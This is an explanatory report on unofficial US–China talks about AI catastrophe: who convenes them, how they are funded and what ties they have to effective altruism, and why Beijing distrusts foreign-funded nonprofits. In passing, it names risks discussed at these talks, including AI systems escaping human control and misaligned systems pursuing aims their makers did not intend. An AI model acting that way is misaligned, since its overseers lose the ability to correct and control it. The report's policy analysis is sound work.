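# Chinese views of Western-funded nonprofits that convene talks on AI risk

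## What are unofficial US–China talks on AI risk, and who convenes them?

Unofficial US–China talks on AI risk are private meetings at which Chinese and American scientists, scholars and former officials discuss how artificial intelligence could cause a disaster and how the two countries might prevent one. Subjects include AI in nuclear command, the loss of human control over advanced systems, and the use of AI to hack computers or make biological weapons. American nonprofits organise many of these meetings. Their money comes largely from American philanthropy, including donors close to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good and treats AI catastrophe as one of its main causes. Chinese participants in these meetings therefore deal with hosts who come from a rival country and are funded largely from there. Very few have said publicly whether they regard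 the hosts as independent, so their views are hard to establish.

Diplomats classify such meetings by who takes part. Track I talks are between governments, Track 1.5 talks mix officials with private experts, and Track II talks involve only private experts. Ryan Hass directs the China centre at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), he describes Track II participants as former officials and experts without a government affiliation.

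The labels "unofficial" and "private expert" are imprecise. An American private expert may have left government recently and may go back. Sarah Beran, the incoming president of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, was the top China official on President Biden's National Security Council, according to NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026). A Chinese private expert often works for a state university or a state institute, so "unofficial" refers to the capacity in which that person speaks, not to their employer.

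Governments value Track II because nothing said there binds them. R. David Edelman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who takes part in the Brookings talks, says it gives them "total deniability". Beran gave NPR an example from her time in office. Military contacts between the two countries had broken off after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. American officials used Track II meetings to float ideas about the level at which contacts might resume and the topics they might cover, then negotiated the resumption through formal channels.

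### What a convener does

A convener is the organisation that starts a dialogue, raises the money, invites the participants and shapes the agenda. One long-running dialogue, on AI and national security, is between Brookings and the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing (Tsinghua CISS). Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, an organisers' account written shortly before the first official talks in 2024, says the two institutions assembled teams of experts on national security technology, with funding from two outside foundations. The teams met regularly in "neutral countries", deliberately out of public view.

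The teams eventually decided they needed a glossary so that each would know exactly what the other meant. At their ninth meeting, in Munich in February 2024, they discussed the first six terms, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "lethality". They compared definitions that the two governments' agencies had already published, rather than negotiating common ones, and planned to release the glossary in instalments. By mid-2026 the dialogue had run for seven years, and Edelman discussed it on stage with Xiao Qian of Tsinghua CISS at a United Nations conference in Geneva.

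The Safe AI Forum (SAIF), a much younger American nonprofit, runs the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which bring senior scientists together to produce joint statements for publication. Participants have included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, who have all won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. The 2024 statement from Venice, which Gardels reprints in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, calls for an international body to bring national AI safety authorities together. It also calls for developers to show their own governments that their systems will not cross agreed red lines, and for research funds that would eventually equal a third of AI research and development spending.

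A signed text gives the convener more influence than a closed conversation does, because someone has to choose the question, choose people who might agree on an answer, and find wording that all of them will accept. Many Track II meetings produce no such text. Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology at Johns Hopkins University and the think tank New America, joined several AI discussions in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026. She told NPR that people speak more candidly there and feel no need to reach a consensus that would become public. In either format, the convener does not fully control the guest list, since Chinese participants may need approval from their employers or the authorities.

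### The main conveners

Six American nonprofits recur in public accounts of these talks.

| Convener | Legal form | Named Chinese counterpart | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe AI Forum (SAIF) | 501(c)(3) nonprofit | Individual scientists, among them Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang | Extreme AI risk |
| Brookings Institution | Nonprofit think tank | Tsinghua CISS | AI in national security |
| Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | Nonprofit think tank | – | AI safety and the governance of the most advanced AI |
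| National Committee on U.S.-China Relations | 501(c)(3) nonprofit | – | Several areas of the relationship |
| Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) | Nonprofit think tank | – | Economics, with AI as one part |
| Asia Society | Nonprofit | International Department of the Communist Party's Central Committee | The whole relationship, with AI as one part |

The National Committee states on its page for NCUSCR's *Summarizing Shenzhen* (2026) that it is a 501(c)(3) organization, a status under the American tax code that lets donors deduct their gifts. A private organization is not necessarily distant from government. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the planned official AI talks on 10 November 2026 at the National Committee's gala in New York, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). At Carnegie, Scott Singer, co-director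 of its China AI Initiative, convenes Track II dialogues, according to his biography on Singer and Munga's (2026) page for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

The Asia Society's dialogue is the only one of the six labelled Track 1.5. Its third meeting took place in Beijing on 25 August 2026 with about 40 participants, and the head of the Party's International Department gave the keynote speech. Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold third Track 1.5 Dialogue in Beijing* (2026) mentions staff of Chinese government departments and local governments. On the American side it mentions only figures from the "strategic and business community", such as John L. Thornton, co-chair of the Society's trustees, whose name is also on the Brookings China centre. If that list is representative, all the officials who took part were Chinese.

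SAIF grew out of FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit. Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk worked with FAR.AI on the first IDAIS meeting and then founded SAIF. FAR.AI housed it as a "fiscally sponsored" project, which means SAIF used FAR.AI's legal and financial structure. FAR.AI's page *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks* dates the separation to the second half of 2024. In May 2025, *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025) announced that the transfer was complete and that FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, had joined SAIF's board in a personal capacity.

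IDAIS first met on 31 October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. Gardels places the meeting at Bletchley Park, but FAR.AI helped organise it and is the more reliable source. The scientists met again in Beijing on 10–11 March 2024, where they recommended red lines that AI development should not cross, and in Venice on 5–8 September 2024. The Berggruen Institute, which had also helped pay for the Brookings–Tsinghua talks, hosted the Venice meeting. The fourth meeting, in Shanghai on 22–25 July 2025, dealt with misalignment, the danger that an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend. As of March 2026, it was the latest meeting listed in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*.

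### The official channel

The two governments have met far less often. Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed an AI dialogue on 15 November 2023, and their delegations met in Geneva in May 2024. Hass calls that meeting "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different ideas of its agenda and what it could achieve. They held no further formal talks on AI risk in the next two years, although the presidents agreed later in 2024 that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons.

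The official channel reopened with Donald Trump's visit to Beijing on 13–15 May 2026, when the two presidents agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* noted at the time that the agenda and format were still undecided. Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai observed that the first round had been approached as a matter of diplomacy and science, whereas trade negotiators were now reportedly coordinating the new one.

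The trade teams handled the next steps. In *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, Stanciuc (2026) reported that Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September, and that the talks did not cover American export controls on chips. Four days later, China's Commerce Ministry announced that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

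Xi's state visit to Washington that same week produced a fuller agreement. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports a dialogue on the risks and benefits of artificial intelligence, a communication channel for AI incidents, and a next round in November. According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the White House version has the same contents but calls the forum the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", where Xinhua uses "artificial intelligence". The White House also says that both sides agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term.

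It is unclear whether the November round took place. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said on 10 November that there had been conversations "at a technical level" but nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026). A week later, neither government had given a date or explained who would staff the incident channel, as EconoTimes noted in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). On 19 November, Xi and Trump held a summit in Shenzhen that covered trade, Taiwan and much else. Xi called for coordination on AI's security risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary on what the two countries should discuss next, still described the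 AI round as set for that month.

### Independence, neutrality and impartiality

A convener that calls itself independent has not thereby said that it is neutral, or that it is fair. Independence is freedom from direction by a government or a donor. Brookings makes this claim at the foot of its commentary on the Tsinghua dialogue, where it professes a commitment to "quality, independence, and impact" and adds that each publication gives the views of its authors alone. (FAR.AI uses the word more narrowly when it calls SAIF "independent": SAIF is now a separate organisation.)

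Neutrality means taking no side and having no view of one's own in a dispute. The same Brookings commentary advises the American government to work with allies and partners "to broaden support for its vision" of how to manage the risks of military AI. An institution that gives one party such advice is not neutral between Washington and Beijing, even if no donor or official pressured it and it holds the meetings in a neutral country.

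Impartiality is a less demanding standard, which means treating both sides fairly, whatever one's own views. The Brookings–Tsinghua glossary is a good example. The teams compared the American and Chinese definitions of a term without treating either as the standard. An American institution can do this even if it has American opinions, and its Chinese partner can check whether it has.

### Four kinds of evidence about Chinese views

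Public statements by Chinese people are the most direct evidence of Chinese views. In October 2026 Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, published *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post on what the November talks would cover. The account wrote that it had spoken with core participants in Track II talks and with "third-party institutions" that shuttle between the two countries, and it came away more optimistic about cooperation. The post is friendly towards these institutions but doesn't name or assess them.

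Scholars write more, though usually about governments. The May 2026 newsletter collected essays in favour of limited cooperation by Xiao Qian and Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua CISS and by Cai Cuihong of Fudan. Cai added that China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks defined by the United States alone. The newsletter cautions that such views are not official policy, but they are not independent of it either, because all three scholars work at state universities under Party leadership, where straying far from the official position in public can harm a career. They also published between 11 and 14 May, as Beijing was preparing for and then hosting Trump's visit, so their support for dialogue that week is weak evidence of their private views. The same pressure makes silence hard to interpret, because a scholar who distrusts or admires an American convener may see no advantage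 in saying so in print.

Institutions' actions are harder to dismiss as politeness. Tsinghua CISS has continued its dialogue with Brookings for seven years, and a department of the Party's Central Committee put its name beside the Asia Society's. Both must think the meetings are worthwhile. But an institution can find a counterpart useful without trusting it, and outsiders mostly see the meetings that took place and seldom learn of the invitations that Chinese institutions declined.

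Western organisers and participants provide a third kind of evidence, with the advantage that they attended the talks. Sacks describes "a sense of shared vulnerability" in the Track II meetings she attends. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general who has taken part in talks on military AI, sees a new willingness on the Chinese side to talk even where they feel China is behind. These witnesses generally believe in the format, and those who run dialogues need them to continue. They also hear only what Chinese colleagues choose to tell Americans. Their testimony deserves more weight when it is less flattering to the organiser, as when Edelman says that the Brookings dialogue takes place in a context "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest".

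NPR reported that a call by American AI companies in September 2026 for a global agreement to slow AI development "did not go over well in China", and that Beijing had accused Washington of using a "Cold War playbook" to hold Chinese AI down. The second complaint is the charge of containment, that the United States seeks to hold back China's development. The complaints NPR reported are about companies and a government. Nonprofits that warn of the same dangers as the companies, and come from the same country, may fall under the same suspicion, but that is an assumption unless a Chinese source says so.

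## Who funds the conveners, and which have ties to effective altruism?

The Safe AI Forum has three known donors, and the two largest treat preventing AI catastrophe as one of their main causes. Brookings and Carnegie receive tens of millions of dollars a year from many funders, and very little of it comes from donors close to effective altruism. But a convener can have ties to the movement other than grants, and a large institution can still depend on a single donor for a particular dialogue.

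### Effective altruism and Coefficient Giving

*The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) traces effective altruism to Silicon Valley and Oxford University in the 2010s. Its followers first focused on global poverty, infectious disease and animal welfare. Many later turned to humanity's long-term future and the fear that a superintelligent machine could ruin it.

The movement's leading grantmaker on AI is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. It grew out of GiveWell, a nonprofit that compares charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Luke Muehlhauser, an analyst there, explained in Inside Philanthropy's *Important But Neglected* that it looks for problems that are important, that other donors neglect and that money can help solve. AI clearly met the first two criteria,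 but whether money could help was much less certain. Open Philanthropy funded AI work anyway because it accepts that many grants will fail so long as a few succeed on a very large scale. It made AI risk a priority in 2016, and by October 2023 it had spent more than $330 million on it, according to Matsakis.

Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* places its AI governance grants in a "longtermism-motivated portfolio". Longtermism is the view that the distant future matters a great deal morally and that people alive today can affect how it goes. Open Philanthropy says it is concerned with "transformative AI", meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

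The label "effective altruist" has become a less reliable guide to who belongs to the movement, so records of grants and jobs are better evidence of a tie than what an organisation calls itself. Open Philanthropy considered itself an effective altruist organisation when Inside Philanthropy wrote about it. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), an appeal to other philanthropists, does not use the term. The movement had lost standing by then, after police arrested one of its biggest backers, the cryptocurrency magnate Sam Bankman-Fried, on fraud charges in 2022. Matsakis describes a former EA organiser in Washington who was trying to distance himself from the movement.

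### Who pays for the Safe AI Forum

Public records show about $2.1 million in grants to SAIF. Open Philanthropy recommended two grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Initiative Committee* page lists a gift from Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype. The Packard Foundation, set up by a co-founder of Hewlett-Packard, lists two grants of its own on its *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* page.

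| Donor | Amount | Year | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $1,167,513 (two grants) | – | SAIF's work on AI policy |
| Jaan Tallinn | $500,000 | 2024 | General support of IDAIS |
| Packard Foundation | $300,000 | 2025 | IDAIS |
| Packard Foundation | $150,000 | 2026 | Core support for IDAIS |

Open Philanthropy's two grants make up 55 per cent of the recorded grant money to SAIF, and Tallinn's gift another 24 per cent. SAIF may have other donors, and each donor's share of its income is unknown. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, lists the two Open Philanthropy grants on its own site, which suggests that it supplied the money.

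Tallinn's gift began with an approach from the Initiative Committee, not an application. The committee seeks out organisations that it thinks can advance a set of priorities, which Tallinn wrote with Andrew Critch, an adviser to the fund. A few anonymous voters then approve or reject each grant. The committee can propose a specific project or support an organisation's general operations, and it listed the IDAIS gift as general support. So Tallinn sought out the dialogues because they suited his priorities, but nothing in the record suggests that he commissioned a particular meeting. In the same year he gave $200,000 to 80,000 Hours, a careers charity and one of the best-known EA organisations. He also gave $4 million to Mila, the Montreal research institute founded by Yoshua Bengio, who takes part in IDAIS.

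Packard is a more conventional donor. The Packard Foundation's *Brookings Institution* page lists five grants totaling $1.74 million, and its *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* page lists five totaling $2.625 million. The grants fund work on subjects such as sustainable development, the American judiciary and nuclear policy. None of this suggests a tie to effective altruism, and Packard's money has made SAIF somewhat less dependent on people whose main interest is AI risk.

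Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to spread their funding in this way. It reports that many of its top grantees want less than half of their money to come from any single source, such as Good Ventures, and it has sometimes offered to match other donors' gifts one for one. It argues that a policy group's funding sources affect "its positioning and influence", so a group that works on European policy does better with identifiably European donors. The appeal does not discuss talks with China, but if its reasoning applies to them, a convener could benefit from having non-American donors. Tallinn is the only non-American among SAIF's three known donors.

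### Who pays for Brookings and Carnegie

Brookings is much larger and richer. Its *Statement of Financial Position* (2025) shows net assets of $509.9 million at the end of June 2025. Impala's profile, *The Brookings Institution*, puts Brookings' 2024 operating budget at about $97.7 million. Gifts and grants supply more than 80 per cent of Brookings' annual revenue, according to its *Finances funding policies*.

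Brookings' *Honor Roll* (2026) lists donors for the year to June 2025 by size of gift. Neither Open Philanthropy nor Good Ventures is on it. The closest to an EA donor is Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving and shares much of the movement's approach. It gave between $50,000 and $99,999. Some donors are anonymous, including one who gave at least $2 million, so the list cannot rule out other EA money.

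Technology companies are much more prominent. Amazon gave between $500,000 and $999,999, Meta between $250,000 and $499,999, and Microsoft between $100,000 and $249,999. In the second half of 2025, Amazon and Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, each gave between $500,000 and $999,999, according to a list that Brookings (2026) prepared under House of Representatives rules.

The honour roll also includes governments and arms manufacturers. Northrop Grumman and the Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office, Taiwan's de facto embassy in Washington, each gave between $250,000 and $499,999. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the Department of the Air Force each gave between $25,000 and $49,999. A reader in Beijing might well find these donors more troubling than any effective altruist, though this is an inference and isn't based on any Chinese statement. Brookings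 has published its donors every year since 1983, so Tsinghua CISS could have known about such gifts throughout the seven years of their dialogue.

Brookings has several rules to limit donors' influence. Under its policy on independence, scholars "have the final word on their research and other activities". Companies, corporate foundations and governments cannot give anonymously. Foreign governments together typically provide less than 5 per cent of its support, according to its *Donor guidelines*. The guidelines also require a review of prospective foreign funders, including their "democratic status" and human rights record. A Chinese state body would presumably struggle to pass, so these rules make it hard for Brookings to balance its American money with Chinese money.

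Two private foundations, which Brookings named in 2024, paid for the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue: the Berggruen Institute, a Los Angeles think tank, and the Minderoo Foundation, the charity of the Australian mining billionaire Andrew Forrest. Neither is an EA grantmaker. Brookings' donor honour roll lists a Minderoo gift of between $1 million and $1.99 million, but Brookings does not break down gifts by project, and the AI talks are only one of its China dialogues. Its *2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes the eleventh round of a separate series, held in Mexico in November 2024 with the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state think tank.

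The Chinese participants knew about Minderoo's role. Forrest gave welcoming remarks at Brookings' public webinar *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* in January 2025, and experts from Tsinghua CISS spoke on the panel. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) give the Chinese centre's account in the introduction to their essay collection, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* They write that the two institutions have "jointly held" 14 rounds of the dialogue since October 2019, and they do not mention funding. It is unclear who pays for the dialogue now.

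Carnegie has received almost as much from Open Philanthropy as SAIF has. Longterm Wiki's *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* reproduces the record of a two-year grant of $597,717 in March 2022, and Good Ventures' *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* records another two-year grant, of $443,732, in April 2025. Both grants paid for research on international AI governance led by Matt Sheehan, a Carnegie specialist in Chinese AI policy. Neither record mentions the Track II dialogues that his colleague Scott Singer convenes.

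Such sums matter much less to an institution of Carnegie's size. Impala's *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* gives an operating budget of about $55.8 million for 2025, so the latest two-year grant equals about 0.8 per cent of one year's budget. Grantable's *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, which draws on tax filings, lists 74 funders from 2021 to 2024. The largest is the Foundation to Promote Open Society, part of George Soros's philanthropic network, which gave $13.9 million between 2022 and 2024.

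Carnegie's funding rules are unusually relevant to dialogues. The Carnegie Endowment's *Funding Policy Statement* bars donors from approving drafts, influencing findings or selecting a project's participants. Carnegie allows anonymous gifts in rare cases, with its board's approval, because of political sensitivities in the regions where it has centres. It also takes government money, but only from "liberal democracies with aligned interests", according to its *Foundation and Government Giving*. This policy excludes the Chinese government and puts Carnegie in financial partnership with one group of states.

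### Grants, incubation, careers and ideas

A convener can be connected to effective altruism through its donors, the organisation that helped set it up, its staff's earlier jobs, or the ideas it promotes. SAIF has all four kinds of connection, and they are closer than those of the two think tanks.

| Tie | SAIF | Brookings | Carnegie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants | Open Philanthropy and Tallinn, $1.67 million | Founders Pledge, under $100,000 in 2024–25 | Open Philanthropy, $1.04 million since 2022 |
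| Incubation | Began inside FAR.AI in 2023 | None (founded in 1916) | None (founded in 1910) |
| Staff careers | Three of four profiled staff worked or studied at GovAI | Unknown | Unknown |
| Ideas | Extreme AI risk is its whole purpose | AI risk is one subject among many | AI risk is one subject among many |

Incubation at FAR.AI gave SAIF a legal home, experienced colleagues and a board member, Adam Gleave. *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* says that the two organisations' missions overlap and that their teams will stay in close contact. FAR.AI is an AI safety organisation, which is not quite the same as an EA one, but AI safety and EA overlap because EA donors paid for so much of the AI safety field. Coefficient Giving acknowledges that it and Good Ventures account for a "concentrated share" of philanthropic money for AI safety.

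FAR.AI has published profiles of four people who worked at SAIF, three of whom had spent time at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation that began at Oxford University. Open Philanthropy gave GovAI $2.5 million in general support in 2024. Fynn Heide, SAIF's executive director, was a research scholar at GovAI, where he studied Chinese AI policy. Saad Siddiqui held a winter fellowship there and looked for areas in which China and the West might cooperate on AI safety. Isabella Duan was an intern there and co-founded the Existential Risk Laboratory at the University of Chicago. The fourth, Conor McGurk, a co-founder of SAIF, came from Meta and the consultancy Deloitte.

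The profiles show that SAIF recruited from a small professional world in which one grantmaker provides much of the funding, but having worked at GovAI does not make someone an effective altruist. Heide and Siddiqui also have expertise unrelated to the movement. Heide researched Chinese technology policy at three other organisations, including the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin, and Siddiqui has a master's degree from Tsinghua.

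Shared ideas are the weakest evidence of a tie to effective altruism, because many people reach the same concerns without its help. The Safe AI Forum's *Our mission* describes reducing "catastrophic risks" through collaboration, which is close to Open Philanthropy's language. But Xiao Qian of Tsinghua CISS expresses a similar concern in the centre's collection, where she writes that the most serious AI risks cross national borders and includes cyberattacks and the misuse of biology among her examples.

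### What else the same donors have funded

The donors behind SAIF have also paid for work on how the United States can stay ahead of China in AI, including controls on the chips China can buy. In 2019, Open Philanthropy made its largest early grant in the field, giving Georgetown University $55 million to establish the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which advises American policymakers on technology and national security. According to Inside Philanthropy, that was half of the roughly $110 million Open Philanthropy had spent on AI risk by then. CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, had worked at IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services.

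Open Philanthropy said it supports CSET to give governments better advice, especially on "great power technology competition". CSET publishes data on semiconductor supply chains, and its researchers have argued for export controls. "Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips", an April 2020 paper by Saif Khan and Carrick Flynn of CSET, recommended that the United States and its allies restrict sales of the equipment that China needs to make such chips itself. Brookings, a convener with almost no EA money, published the paper, so this line of argument has never been confined to organisations that effective altruists fund.

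Several other grants concern chips. Coefficient Giving says it supported two American think tanks, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and RAND, to explore "on-chip enforcement mechanisms", features built into a chip to limit how people can use it. Tallinn gave the company Saturn Data $500,000 in 2024 for prototypes of a similar device. He also gave the Center for AI Safety $300,000 for research relevant to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that administers export controls. Matsakis reported in 2023 that some of Washington's new AI policy groups, most of them linked to effective altruism, wanted tighter limits on chip exports to China.

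Open Philanthropy has also funded CSIS, a Washington think tank whose economic dialogue with China also covers AI. Its list of AI governance grants up to 2020 includes one to CSIS but none to Brookings or Carnegie.

None of this shows that SAIF supports chip controls. A grantmaker with a large budget can pay for dialogue with China through one organisation and for competition with China through another. Open Philanthropy wrote that for many policy goals it could not tell whether success would make the world safer or more dangerous, and that it therefore put much of its money into research and advice. Someone who suspects American motives could still see a single strategy in the two sets of grants. The public records don't rule this out, but they contain no evidence that anyone coordinated the grants.

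### What funding can show about control of the agenda

A grant is good evidence that a donor wanted an organisation to exist or to do more of something, but it does little to establish who chose a meeting's topic or guests. The published records give only sums, dates and one-line purposes, and any instructions from the donor would be in private correspondence.

Donors can also shape an agenda without giving instructions. They fund organisations whose aims match their own, so those organisations grow while others with different aims stay small or never start. Even if SAIF set its whole programme itself, the range of dialogues on offer would still lean towards the dangers that Open Philanthropy and Tallinn worry about most. All four IDAIS meetings listed by March 2026 dealt with extreme risk. That is consistent with donor influence, but equally consistent with the simpler explanation that Bengio,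 Andrew Yao and the other scientists are worried about it themselves.

The Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint, argues that money for think tanks often comes with strings attached, leading to censorship and the filtering of opinions. Its argument is about governments and special interests that pay for research. It is a reason to ask whether a dialogue's funders attach strings, but it does not show that they do.

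Written rules give some protection against donor influence. Carnegie bars donors from selecting participants. Selection is one of a convener's most important powers because who attends largely determines what the group can agree on. Outsiders cannot easily check whether an institution follows such a rule, and it is unclear whether SAIF restricts its donors in the same way.

Dependence on a donor can also make a convener cautious, even if the donor asks for nothing. SAIF seems the most exposed, because Open Philanthropy's grants are the largest it is known to have received. A similar loss would barely affect Carnegie. But an institution's total budget can be misleading, because a dialogue usually has its own funding. Brookings, for example, could easily survive without Forrest's money, but Colin Kahl, a former under-secretary of defence who works on the Brookings–Tsinghua AI talks, said that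 they "would not be possible without the support of the Minderoo Foundation", according to the press report *‘No Harm to Citizens’*.

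## Why does the Chinese state distrust foreign-funded nonprofits and American warnings about AI?

Chinese security officials say that foreign governments use foundations, research projects and paid consultancies as cover for spying and political interference. Their complaint is aimed at intelligence services and political organisations. Chinese diplomats and state media separately complain that Washington and American companies present a struggle for dominance in AI as a concern for safety. Chinese officials could easily extend either complaint to the nonprofits that convene AI talks, but public examples are hard to find.

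### Foreign money as cover

The National Endowment for Democracy (NED) is the standard Chinese example of a nonprofit that works for a government. It is a Washington grantmaker that supports media, labour and human rights groups abroad. It is legally private, but Congress provides nearly all of its budget. In a 2022 fact sheet, China's foreign ministry called it one of the American government's "white gloves", Chinese political slang for respectable go-betweens who handle business that someone more powerful wants to keep at a distance.

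If nonprofits can work this way, private legal status is no reassurance, because a government would want its go-between to look private. The argument is strong against the NED, since anyone can trace its money to Congress. It is much weaker against an organisation funded by private gifts, unless someone can show that officials steer it. Brookings is mostly this kind of organisation, though it also receives small gifts from American government agencies.

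The Ministry of State Security, which handles both espionage and counter-espionage, often issues public warnings to scholars. In May 2024 it warned them about foreign NGOs and foundations. It alleged that two foreign organisations, which it did not name, had stolen "environmental data" from China's nature reserves under academic cover, according to Dang, in *China's spy ministry raises alert over foreign NGO theft of 'environmental data'*. The ministry said one case involved luring local staff with inducements that included sex.

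More often the ministry describes an approach to one researcher. Its June 2026 article *落入间谍陷阱的他，“自救”成功* (roughly, "He fell into a spy's trap and saved himself") tells the story of a man surnamed Zhang, who had worked on a classified project during his doctorate in China and then went abroad as a postdoctoral researcher. There he met a foreigner who claimed to be a project manager at an investment consultancy. The foreigner praised his work, gave him dinners, presents and trips, and offered him a well-paid role as an adviser. The first questions were ordinary academic ones in Zhang's field, so he signed a contract.

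After the manager learned that Zhang would be joining a Chinese defence manufacturer, a second contact appeared, and the two began to ask about classified projects. Zhang told them some of what he knew. Back in China, counter-espionage training at work made him suspicious, so he broke off contact and eventually told his employer. The ministry found that both contacts were intelligence officers. It did not prosecute him, because Chinese law allows leniency for people who come forward after foreign agents deceive them abroad.

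An aerospace researcher surnamed Zhao received seven years in prison after supplying information to foreign agents, according to a ministry text that Red Star News republished as *国安部披露* (2026). The agents cultivated Zhao during a research visit with meals, travel and gifts, then paid "consulting fees". Zhao kept supplying information after returning to China. China.com's *“我要举报我的资助人”* (2026), or "I want to report my sponsor", describes an engineer at an aircraft-engine institute who reported the person who had funded him. According to its headline, spies sponsored university students for years in the hope of a later return.

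The ministry has also warned scholars who travel for joint projects that foreign intelligence services seek them out, according to Global Times' *State security authorities disclose Chinese scholar coerced into espionage*. In March 2025 it added surveys, academic exchanges and hobby groups to its list of covers for intelligence work, Global Times' *Foreign espionage agencies conduct intelligence collection under guise of surveys* (2025) reported. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation, concludes in *MSS sensationalizes national security awareness* that the ministry "casts suspicion on scholarly exchange".

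A scholar who knows these stories might find parts of an AI dialogue uncomfortably familiar. Conveners may pay for flights and hotels, host dinners and invite specialists to explain how their country thinks about a sensitive technology. But the ministry has not drawn this comparison in any of these warnings. In its stories, the people who approached researchers posed as consultants, sponsors or friends, and none of them was running a dialogue. After Zhang's case, the ministry advised scholars to be vigilant abroad and report approaches quickly, but did not tell them to stay at home.

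Western security services have the same fear about Chinese money. On 30 September 2026 Britain's MI5 warned that a Chinese organisation was funding academic research, including on AI, for China's state security service. More than 100 academics in Britain had contributed to its projects, according to AsiaOne's *UK accuses China of using academics to spy on AI* (2026). If MI5 is right, officials in Beijing know how a state can use a research funder because their own government does it.

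### Sanctions on named organisations

In a few cases Beijing has gone beyond warnings and imposed sanctions on foreign nonprofits by name.

| Organisation | Main source of money | Date of sanctions | Occasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Endowment for Democracy | US Congress | December 2019 | An American law supporting protesters in Hong Kong |
| Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), Berlin | A private German foundation | March 2021 | European Union sanctions over Xinjiang |
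| Hudson Institute, Washington | Mostly private donors | April 2023 | Its event for Taiwan's president, Tsai Ing-wen |

These organisations have very different funders, so funding alone cannot explain why Beijing chose them. Each case involved a dispute over Hong Kong, Xinjiang or Taiwan, which Beijing considers internal affairs. Hudson's case is the most relevant to a convener, because Beijing punished it for hosting Taiwan's leader. The foreign ministry barred organisations and individuals in China from cooperating with it. Brookings has accepted money from Taiwan's de facto embassy without losing its partner at Tsinghua, which suggests that Beijing objects much more to hosting Taiwan's leader than to accepting a Taiwanese donation.

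None of the three is among the six main conveners of AI talks. Brookings and the Asia Society are probably not under a ban like Hudson's, since Tsinghua continues its dialogue with Brookings and the Party decided to hold a meeting with the Asia Society in August 2026. SAIF's executive director, Fynn Heide, once did research at MERICS, but this evidently did not prevent SAIF's dialogue from meeting in Shanghai in July 2025, four years after the sanctions on MERICS.

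The same reasoning is less helpful for Carnegie, CSIS and the National Committee, whose Chinese counterparts in AI talks are less visible. A government can also take measures that, unlike sanctions, are not public.

### The September 2026 call for a slowdown

The dispute over American AI warnings became much sharper in September 2026. Di (2026), in *“拔掉插头也没用”，AI吓跑工程师*, an article for the Chinese magazine *Nanfengchuang*, reports that this began when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, left the American AI company Anthropic on 8 September. He warned publicly that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone before the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed him and put the chance of this happening within ten years at more than 10 per cent.

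Four days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He had long argued for advancing AI while doing safety research to reduce the risks, but now he wrote that more safety work was no longer enough and that the leading laboratories had to slow the improvement of their models. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported him within hours.

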